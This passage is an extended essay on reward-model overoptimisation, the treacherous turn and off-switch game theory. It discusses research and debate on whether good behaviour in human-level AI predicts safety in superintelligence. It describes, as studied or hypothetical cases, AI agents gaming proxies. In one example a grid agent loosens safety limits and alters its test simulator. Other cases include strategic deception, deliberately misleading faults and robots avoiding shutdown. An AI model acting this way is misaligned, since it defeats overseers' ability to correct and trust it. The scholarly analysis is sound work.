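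The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by how far the selected answers diverge from the model's usual ones, in a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to about 6 when *n* is 1,000 and about 10 when *n* is 60,000. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward follows

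R = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α measures how much the first bit of optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward rises to a peak of 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls back to zero at *d* = 10, where the answer is no better than the model's first attempt. Beyond that, the reward is negative. These values are only for easy arithmetic. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would mean choosing among roughly 200 billion answers, and the experiment went no further than about *d* = 3.2. Within that range, however, the formula predicted the results well. Gao and colleagues settled on it after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted those up to *n* = 60,000.

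They fitted a similar curve for reinforcement learning, with β log *d* in place of β*d*, so the reward falls more slowly as the divergence grows. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) later found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this second curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Removing the explicit proxy therefore doesn't seem to prevent overoptimisation.

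Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread, then the true reward still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to favour length, and a strong search would then find answers that are far too long. A household robot would have the same problem if it learned what people like from ordinary houses and its search then led it to arrangements that no house has ever had.

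Several of their findings are more favourable to Barnett. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the decline was slower. More data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Most relevant to superintelligence, making the language model itself larger did not worsen overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. Two model sizes provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that capability and optimisation pressure can increase separately.

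They also warned against extrapolating the curves, which they thought might break down once a model could manipulate the proxy deliberately. None of their models was capable enough to do so. Their gold reward also left out the mistakes that real judges make. As an example of such a mistake, they cited an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

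### Abrupt changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that making an agent more capable can suddenly make its behaviour worse. They built nine flawed proxies for the true reward across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of increasing capability on each proxy, mostly by enlarging the network. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. If household robots got worse this abruptly, their makers would have no gradual decline to warn them to stop.

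In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The aim was to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other drivers a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car stayed stuck. The larger networks had found a better way to maximise the proxy, and the smaller ones had behaved well only because they hadn't found it.

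Barnett's record of successes can't rule out this kind of failure, since nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour pointed to it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On at least one task, each detector did little better than chance at telling bad agents from acceptable ones.

The results are less alarming overall than the traffic example. Of the four examples the researchers checked, it was the only one in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so it is a poor model of a proxy that usually agrees with the goal. But the true reward also fell in cases where the correlation was positive. In four of the nine cases, larger networks did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. More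 capable agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores went up. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting. Training an agent for longer on another Riverraid proxy lowered the true reward, even though larger networks had done no harm with that proxy.

All of these experiments are several years old and used small networks or early language models.

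### Measurements and proofs from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with much stronger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that optimising against each one could reach. More data raised this peak, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted those proxies almost as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

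They derived the form from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent true reward that follows a bell curve. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the divergence that the developer allows, σ the spread of the rewards and *p* the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question, the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of *K* and the logarithm limits the possible gain. When *K* is smaller, the system isn't searching hard enough to use all its information about people's preferences. When the logarithm is smaller, searching harder can't help, because there is no information to guide the extra search. If *p* stays the same and *pM* rises from a thousand to a million, the possible gain rises by only about 40%. A company would need enormously more feedback for its robot to benefit from a much harder search.

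Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should set the allowed divergence according to the amount of data, at about log(*pM*). This is more useful than Garrabrant's advice not to push a system too far, because it gives developers some idea of where to stop before anything has gone wrong. The pattern persisted when they made a third of the comparisons misleading, and when they used an idealised form of reinforcement learning. However, their experiments used a stand-in for people, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Their bound also limits only how much good optimisation can do, and doesn't imply that going too far leads to disaster.

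The argument needs something like the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) to show that the result would be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues consider objectives that score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and use a humanoid robot to explain why the danger comes from competence. A robot controlled by an untrained network with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot maximises a random objective, it does everything in its power to bring about some arbitrary state of the world, probably one that looks nothing like the present. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

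Their theorem shows that if an agent that fully maximises a fixed objective is to stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least *D*/*a* of information about people's preferences. *D* grows with the gap between the threshold and what a random objective typically delivers, and *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about whichever single outcome is easiest to guarantee. Dividing by *a* matters because any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective has to identify a great many.

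The total depends on the values assumed. If the threshold is 0.5, the figure for a random objective is 0.01 and *a* is one in a billion, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the total is about 2.3 billion bits. Each choice between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so people would have to make billions of choices. But 2.3 billion bits is less than 300 megabytes, and the text a language model learns from contains a good deal of information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the objective might need millions or billions of them.

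The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one broken vase is bad reveals nothing about the next. The paper acknowledges this limitation and gives a second theorem, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. It argues that the requirement would probably still be very large. Neither theorem covers a robot that understood why people mind broken vases, because that robot would generalise between groups as well.

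They do answer LeCun's plan to improve guardrails one at a time. They agree that designers can usually patch an objective once they have identified a particular failure, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. In their example, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid has to reduce the number of outages and pass regular simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. An engineer can forbid both changes only after thinking of them.

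The paper's other main result supports the opposite conclusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any information about people's preferences, however little, is enough for some proxy, optimised to some limited level, to do better than acting without information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right level of optimisation. A developer can approximate that level by keeping a system close to a base model that behaves acceptably, or by stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the system moved along the curve but did not improve the curve.

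As a second remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest an objective that keeps changing as the system learns more about what people want. Neither theorem about catastrophe applies to such an objective. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues had estimated the effect for reinforcement learning. If developers train a new reward model on fresh feedback in each of *k* equal stages, the final gold reward rises by β*d* log *k*. The formula must fail at some point, because otherwise enough rounds of feedback would make any proxy safe.

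### How hard a superintelligence would have to search

The argument assumes that a superintelligence would search widely for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure and act on it. But a system that can search this widely may not do so. A robot able to get a kitchen as clean as an operating theatre could still stop when the kitchen is clean enough for dinner. In Gao and colleagues' one direct comparison, the more capable model did not exploit its proxy any more than the less capable one. How far a system searches depends partly on how developers train it and what they ask it to do.

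But developers have a reason to want strong optimisation. Marklund and colleagues point out that superintelligence promises to do things people don't know how to do, such as curing a cancer by a method nobody has thought of. A system that stays close to familiar actions is unlikely to find that method. Limiting a cleaning robot's search sacrifices little, because people already know how to clean a house and would hardly notice the difference between a very good plan and the best possible one. The same limit could deprive a drug company of most of the value it wanted from a superintelligence.

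The argument also assumes that the search improves faster than the proxy. This is Garrabrant's relative scale again, with the search as the part that suggests plans and the proxy as the checker. The evidence is mixed. Larger reward models withstand more optimisation pressure, which supports Barnett's view, because a more capable AI could also supply a better model of what people want. But Aouad and colleagues found that extra comparisons raise the achievable reward very slowly, so developers could hardly keep up by collecting more of the same feedback.

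Finally, the argument treats the safeguard as a score that the system tries to maximise or a barrier that it tries to get round. That is accurate for a whitelist but may not be for Barnett's strong robot, which by stipulation follows its moral constraints genuinely and so would reject a plan to sweep dirt under the rug even if the plan scored well. Someone who accepts Demski's argument can reply that the robot's restraint must have come from training against some imperfect measure, and that a more capable system, trained harder, would find the gaps in that measure too. Pan's traffic networks show that this can happen, although they lacked the understanding of a commute's purpose that a robot of human intelligence would have.

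## The case that good behaviour in a weaker system proves little

Someone could doubt that the robot is good news for aligning a superintelligence even if engineers studied its design and safeguards for years and found nothing wrong. If a method that would fail in a superintelligence produces the same considerate robot as a method that wouldn't, the robot's behaviour can't show which method its makers used.

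The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also circulated separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines a period in which AI operates trains, cars, military vehicles and household robots. There are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter machines. As the machines get smarter, accidents become rarer. After years of such data, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

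While things go well with the household robots in Bostrom's story, a group of researchers is testing a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it from affecting the outside world. It behaves well, and its behaviour inspires more confidence as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects is hard to believe after a long history of false alarms, and the industry has invested too much to stop. The researchers let the AI out, with disastrous results. As Bostrom puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

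### Two kinds of treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a system's change from cooperative to harmful behaviour once it is capable enough. In the best-known version, the system cooperates strategically because it wants something its makers don't want and knows they can still switch it off or retrain it. A household robot in this position would clean carefully to avoid frightening its owner and being sent back to the factory. Once nobody could stop it, it would do what it had wanted to do from the start. A smarter robot would also be better at working out what reassures people, so its behaviour could keep improving until it turned.

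Bostrom warned against reading this too narrowly. For example, the system need not care about its own survival. If it expected its programmers to replace it with a new design with similar goals, it might deliberately malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way. The programmers would examine the fault, believe they had learned something valuable, and trust the next system more. Even a fault they had found and repaired would then be poor evidence of safety.

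In the other version, the AI isn't pretending, at least to begin with. In Bostrom's example, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant company and making money, and it gets better at these as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too strong to stop, it does this, and if not, it may hide the idea until it is. A cleaning robot could change in the same way, cleaning for years because that is the best way it knows to keep the house clean, then working out that the house would stay cleaner without the family in it.

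An inspector can look for the strategic robot's plan, because the plan exists while the robot is behaving well. The sincere robot has no plan yet, so even someone who could read its thoughts perfectly would find only a wish for a clean house. Barnett's strong description excludes the strategic robot, which only pretends to keep its moral constraints, but it's less clear that it excludes the sincere one. That robot may genuinely keep every constraint it has and later think of something that none of them covers.

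### How far success should change anyone's mind

Bostrom's story shows that a good robot is compatible with a later disaster, but the robot could still be useful evidence. How useful depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses: that the methods behind the robot scale, and that they fail above human level. If the methods scale, the robot has a 0.9 chance of working. If they fail later, it still has a 0.8 chance. Once it has worked, the probability that the methods scale is

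0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

So the robot's success hardly changes the probability. But if the robot had only a 0.3 chance of working under the pessimistic hypothesis, the same success would raise the probability to 0.75. The table also shows what would happen if the robot failed.

| Chance of success if the methods fail above human level | Likelihood ratio of a success | Belief in scaling after a success | Belief in scaling after a failure |
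|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Barnett and his critics could agree about the robot and the arithmetic and still disagree about whether 0.8 or 0.3 is the right figure. Their dispute is therefore about what the pessimistic theory predicted for human-level systems, which few earlier writers had said, though Bostrom is a partial exception. A commenter who debated Barnett about language models cited Bostrom's passage to show that pessimists had expected AI to become easier to direct until the treacherous turn. Barnett replied that the machines that get safer in the story are narrow, and that he wouldn't have made his argument about self-driving cars in 2019. The household robots are narrow, but the AI in the sandbox is general and also passes its tests. However, Bostrom wrote only that the pattern "could be the case", which is a much weaker claim than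 giving it a probability of 0.8.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who critiqued the pessimists' case shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks pessimists often use evidence inconsistently. They treat episodes of bad behaviour, such as the strange and hostile conversations of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the scarcity of such episodes as evidence that alignment is easy. Carlsmith allows that someone may learn nothing from either and use the bad cases only as illustrations, but anyone who does learn from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones.

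The table supports him, with a qualification. A pessimist who expected success with probability 0.8 should lower her belief in scaling from 0.5 to 0.33 after a failure, but raise it only to 0.53 after a success. It is reasonable for her to react more strongly to failure, because she expected success, but she shouldn't ignore successes altogether, because small changes add up. Ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would more than triple the odds, though successes from ten robots made in the same factory would not be independent.

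Some people in 2019 must also have given weight to a third hypothesis, that the methods would fail before they produced a decent human-level robot. Suppose someone thought the three equally likely, and gave the robot a 0.1 chance of working under the new hypothesis and, as before, 0.8 if the methods fail above human level and 0.9 if they scale. After the robot works, the probability that the methods scale rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and the probability that they fail above human level rises from 0.33 to 0.44. This person has good reason to be more optimistic, but mostly because the methods didn't fail early. The robot's success is almost no evidence about whether methods that work at human level will also work on a superintelligence.

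A participant in the December 2023 thread thought it would matter enormously to learn that training on human feedback still worked on a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Someone who had always been sure it would work could be unmoved, but few people had good reason to be that sure.

The robot's success could even make a person more worried overall. In another essay, Carlsmith considers when someone should expect to become more worried as evidence comes in. Generally, a person who thinks disaster unlikely should expect to worry less over time. But if the danger depends on something that may not happen, such as human-level AI arriving by some date, she may learn that the danger is real before she learns whether she will survive it. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within twenty years, and a 30% chance of ending in disaster if it does. The total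 risk is 12%. After seeing the robot succeed, she might lower the second figure to 20% but raise the first to 80%, because somebody has now built a machine of human intelligence. The total risk rises to 16%, even though alignment looks easier. Similarly, the commenter who debated Barnett about language models had become more hopeful about the technical problem because of them, but also more inclined to expect powerful AI soon, and still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%.

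### Turner and Habryka on what counts as a prediction

Barnett's robot was a response to Alex Turner's complaint about untestable theories. Turner had proposed whitelisting five years earlier and had since become a critic of much alignment theory. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he would happily bet on many things, but that predictions were difficult here for the same reason it had been difficult to predict trouble at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed. "I expect AI to look pretty great until it explodes," he wrote. In his view, training tends to hide problems as well as remove them.

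Turner answered that if his own theory turns out right, and Habryka's spreads its probability over more outcomes, the evidence favours Turner's. He considered it a weakness in a theory to allow anything to happen before the explosion. Habryka replied that their theories would probably make the same predictions in the short term, so both would get equal credit. Evidence that could distinguish them would come later, when there was a decent chance that everyone would be dead. He agreed that this was unfortunate but said it was consistent with probability theory. If people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, he would count that against his view.

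Both men applied the rule correctly. Suppose ten things could happen in the next few years. If a vague theory gives each a probability of 0.1, and Turner's theory gives 0.6 to the one that happens, the likelihood ratio is six to one in Turner's favour. If Habryka's theory also gave it 0.6, the ratio is one and the outcome doesn't favour either theory. They disagreed about which of these two cases describes Habryka's theory. Habryka's prediction that "it will look great" rules something out, so Turner was a little unfair to describe the theory as compatible with anything. But it is much less specific than a forecast of how a model will behave when someone changes its training.

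Turner denied that the predictions were the same. His views about risk came from the theory he used for everyday AI research, which predicted many details, and his estimate of how hard alignment is changed from week to week as results came in. He gave several examples of where he thought common ideas about AI risk had done badly. One was constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible training examples against a written principle such as "be nice", and the developer trains it only on those it approves. Turner argued that anyone who thought an AI's reasoning about its own future outputs was a deep unsolved puzzle should have expected this to go poorly, but it had worked pretty well. Another was steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed quantity to its internal activity. He recalled predicting the steering vector results in a conversation with Habryka,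 who had expected the opposite.

The steering vectors are the better example because, by Turner's account, he and Habryka had each made a forecast beforehand. They also show why the argument is hard to settle. Habryka could admit that he was wrong about steering vectors, accept all of Turner's account of present models, and still expect a treacherous turn in later ones. His revised theory would fit the evidence just as well as Turner's. But someone who repeatedly revises their theory this way should ask what still supports the prediction of disaster. Someone who expected a superintelligence to turn against humans because they thought human values were too fragile to teach to a machine needs another reason if machines then learn those values fairly well.

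Another commenter wasn't changing their mind much, because things had gone almost exactly as they expected. They said that if someone had described GPT-4's training to them in 2019, they would have correctly predicted how it behaves, though nobody can check this now. They also said training on human feedback would stop working in opaque systems that act on their own over long periods and know a great deal about their situation. They didn't expect the breakdown to look like a chatbot following instructions too literally, because a capable system wouldn't be that stupid. This prediction is more useful than saying the training will fail "at superintelligence", an answer Barnett's side had asked people not to give, but it has no date or measurable threshold.

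Two years later, Barnett renewed the charge with two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president. Barnett and his colleagues wrote that they had expected a book with that title to be full of evidence, and that it was not. Their demand for evidence is fair, but an event can be predictable without precedents. Astronomers who saw a body the size of the Moon heading for their planet could be confident of the result even if nothing like it had ever hit the planet before, because they would be relying on physics that people had already tested in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable theory of how a mind changes as it becomes more intelligent, and they say themselves that the field lacks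 one.

### Looking for the plan

Barnett also answered Bostrom more directly. In the discussion about language models, he said that these models were already general and that their good behaviour was plainly not part of a long-term strategy to take over. They do what people ask and almost nothing more. Bostrom's central explanation for early good behaviour was that the AI would be biding its time. Barnett thought this explanation didn't fit language models, and that this should make people noticeably more optimistic.

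*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* gives another reason to treat the absence of visible scheming as evidence. Current models aren't intelligent enough to hide scheming in their written reasoning unless their developers train them to, and the essay reports that nobody has observed them scheming to take over the world. It questions why they would suddenly start. A system that goes gradually from being unable to plot to plotting undetectably should pass through a stage at which it plots badly. If researchers look carefully during that stage and find nothing, undetected plotting becomes less likely. But developers may have removed the visible signs by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning looked bad, in which case finding nothing is much weaker evidence.

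None of this addresses the version of the argument in which the weaker system's good behaviour is sincere, as the commenter debating Barnett pointed out. The commenter thought it plausible that GPT-4 was not plotting but had values slightly different from what people want. If it became much more intelligent while its values stayed the same, it would eventually notice the difference and begin to plot. The commenter wasn't confident of this, and conceded that it probably wouldn't happen so neatly, because developers would train a new model instead of making the old one smarter, and the training would change the values too. Barnett called the view reasonable.

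### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument beyond what an AI is hiding by dividing the future into Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so people can watch a method fail and try again. After, a superintelligence could kill everyone if it tried, and its makers would not get to learn from a mistake. Researchers have to align it using methods that they could test only Before. A commenter on the forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduced a supplement to the book that explains the idea, and readers debated it there at length.

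The supplement compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone considering a co-worker called Bob for dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good conduct there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Household robots have even less opportunity to seize power than Bob does, so every test of one takes place Before.

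Developers might try to simulate an opportunity for the AI to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dismiss this, but they say the developers would need a theory of how the AI thinks in order to know whether the simulation produced the same state of mind as a real opportunity. They would also need a theory of how its mind changes on the way to superintelligence, especially if the AI designs successors unlike itself. The first real test of either theory would come when the AI could actually take over. Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they understand a system very well, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands AI well enough.

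*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends the same position with cases from engineering and war. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio in case something went wrong. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An off switch can fail in the same way, because it lets people correct nearly any mistake in a robot except one that makes the robot resist being switched off.

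The essay's second example, the Mars Observer probe, shows how tests can miss a serious fault. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test parts of the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months in space. They also understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands how an AI system works.

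### Gradual change and useful warnings

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that the first serious AI failure is very unlikely to also be the last. It predicts that AI will gain power over many generations rather than in one jump, working first as interns, then as junior staff, then as managers of other AIs. For disaster to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. An early model would also have to care enough about the success of later ones to wait for them. The piece predicts that failures will grow in size, and that if people do lose, it will be after missing many chances to prevent it.

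Critics in the discussion answered that gradual change doesn't remove the gap. A developer can repeatedly find a scheming model, retrain it and improve the monitoring. But until a model that could take over exists, nobody can know whether the improved monitoring would catch it. A competent schemer also has a reason not to try early, because a failed attempt would expose it. One reader thought a model with a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected a more powerful rival to replace it. *Irretrievability* illustrates the point about gradual change with the German invasion of France in 1940. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France didn't have time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

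Whether gradual change helps therefore depends partly on its speed. France had days, while the researcher was thinking of years. It also depends on which kind of turn people are worried about. A strategic robot might conceal its discoveries through every generation. A sincere one would probably find small improper ways of satisfying its goal before the catastrophic one, and it would have no reason to hide them. A robot that wants its owner to be happy, for example, will presumably discover flattery well before brain surgery, which would give its makers a chance to notice. The first discovery can still be a bad one, as it was when the traffic networks suddenly stopped a car on the ramp.

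Another commenter objected that the argument was too abstract to show how likely failure is. Conditions where mistakes are survivable differ from conditions where they aren't, but the two could be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. I think this objection works against any argument based on novelty alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that moving to Australia doesn't give a machine a new reason to misbehave, whereas the power to take over might.

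Carlsmith accepts that a method has to generalise safely on what he calls the first safety-critical try, but he thinks the standard is lower than the pessimists suppose. An AI with long-term goals of its own would need almost exactly the right ones, whereas an AI that follows instructions needs only to reject the option of seizing power whenever that option really comes up, and can be strange in other ways. He compares it to an image classifier that makes mistakes no human would make but is still reliable enough to use on new pictures. Present models already carry their good behaviour over to unfamiliar situations fairly well, which gives him some comfort, though much less where a model might be faking that behaviour. He also shares the pessimists' alarm at having to rely at all on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives.

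*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also treats an AI takeover as plausible, and disputes only Yudkowsky's confidence that it is more than 98% likely. The size of the gap between Before and After matters here. Under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a commenter argued that there is a huge range of capability in which AI would exceed human experts but could not take over alone, and that the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant estimated that a three-year period with near-human systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. Another doubted that anyone could model such a period with much confidence.

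People would also have to recognise a warning when they got one. The researcher who expected growing failures admitted that developers might explain them away. This researcher asked what evidence from current systems would change a pessimist's mind. One commenter proposed testing whether models almost never fail at safety-related tasks within their abilities, such as not deleting a user's code and not lying in their written reasoning. A pass would substantially change this commenter's expectations, though probably not their overall view. A second commenter, also worried about superintelligence, warned against the test because developers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will treat every drop as progress, even if models have only learned which failures people can see.

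## Designs meant to accept shutdown at any level of intelligence

If developers could prove that a robot will let people switch it off, they wouldn't have to infer this from its behaviour. The proof might also cover a superintelligence if it assumed nothing about the system's intelligence. Several researchers have therefore looked for designs that can be shown mathematically to give a system no reason to resist shutdown. Such a design would be a small part of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares say the field lacks. But a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and a household robot may meet an assumption that a superintelligence doesn't.

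### Robbie and the off switch

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, explains one such design with a robot butler called Robbie and its owner, Harriet. Robbie treats Harriet's orders as evidence of what she wants, which it can only estimate, rather than as its goals. *Book Review: Human Compatible*, an essay on Russell's 2019 book, says that when the owner of such a robot shouts and lunges for the off switch, the robot should learn that something it is doing is unwelcome, even if it can't tell what. Stopping then serves its goal better than carrying on.

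*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door. A robot with a fixed goal of going to the park tries to get past her, while one trying to work out what she wants concludes that she doesn't want the children to go.

Russell and three co-authors turned the idea into a simple game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. She knows whether *U* is positive, but she can't write down all her preferences, so the robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. It tries to get as much value for her as it can, and it moves first, with three options:

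- It can act at once without giving her a chance to intervene, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action only if *U* is positive, so deferring to her is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). If the robot decides without her, it can get at most the average of *U*, or 0 if that average is negative. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This is true even if the robot is almost certain that its plan is good, and the proof assumes no limit on the robot's intelligence.

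The result depends on Harriet having a reason to press the switch. A robot gains nothing by letting lightning shut it off, because lightning is as likely to strike during a good plan as during a bad one. But if Harriet stops the robot only when its plan is bad, her decision gives it useful information.

Suppose Robbie wants to throw out a pile of papers. They are rubbish with probability 0.6, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to Harriet. They are her tax records with probability 0.4, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Throwing them out without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If Robbie asks first and Harriet always answers correctly, Robbie throws out the papers only if they are rubbish, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

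If Harriet gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, she sometimes keeps rubbish and sometimes lets Robbie destroy her records. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so it is still the best option. Now suppose Robbie looks through the papers and becomes 99% sure that they are rubbish.

| Robbie's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Harriet's error rate | Acting | Switching off | Deferring |
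|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

When Robbie is 99% sure, it no longer defers to the fallible Harriet, though it would still defer to one who never made mistakes. With these payoffs, it stops deferring once it is more than about 89% sure. If she were wrong only 5% of the time, it would stop at about 97%. So a robot can stop deferring just because it has learned more, even if its goal and Harriet stay the same.

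Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π is the chance that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and she judges well, and less when it expects her to overrule its best guess about a plan that seems clearly good or clearly bad. If Δ is negative, the robot either acts without her or switches itself off, depending on the sign of μ.

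A robot should sometimes refuse to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give her an off switch. But adults may be in much the same position as the toddler if a superintelligence proposes plans they can't understand. Its designers could try to keep it deferring to people by making it less certain of what people want than its evidence warrants, but this makes a system less useful. In the researchers' simulations, usefulness fell more when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

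This design can work on a superintelligence only if the system stays uncertain about what people want and people remain good enough at judging its plans. Both conditions are easier to meet with a household robot that plans to throw out some papers.

### A robot with the wrong model

The proof also assumes that the robot has the right probabilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it doesn't. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

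The human's order to stop doesn't affect the faulty robot's choice, because both of the values it considers possible are better than stopping. In 5% of games, the sign error coincides with the bad case and she loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9 to that average, so her expected result is negative whatever orders she gives.

Carey then tried several fixes. If designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can tell it to take the safe action and order a shutdown if it doesn't. The human then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, it will, and the human takes the loss again. Another fix, giving the robots a large reward for shutting down, makes the working ones shut down too, so the human gets 0.

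He also tried giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on. This works if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it brings any benefit, such as letting the robot reuse the button's parts.

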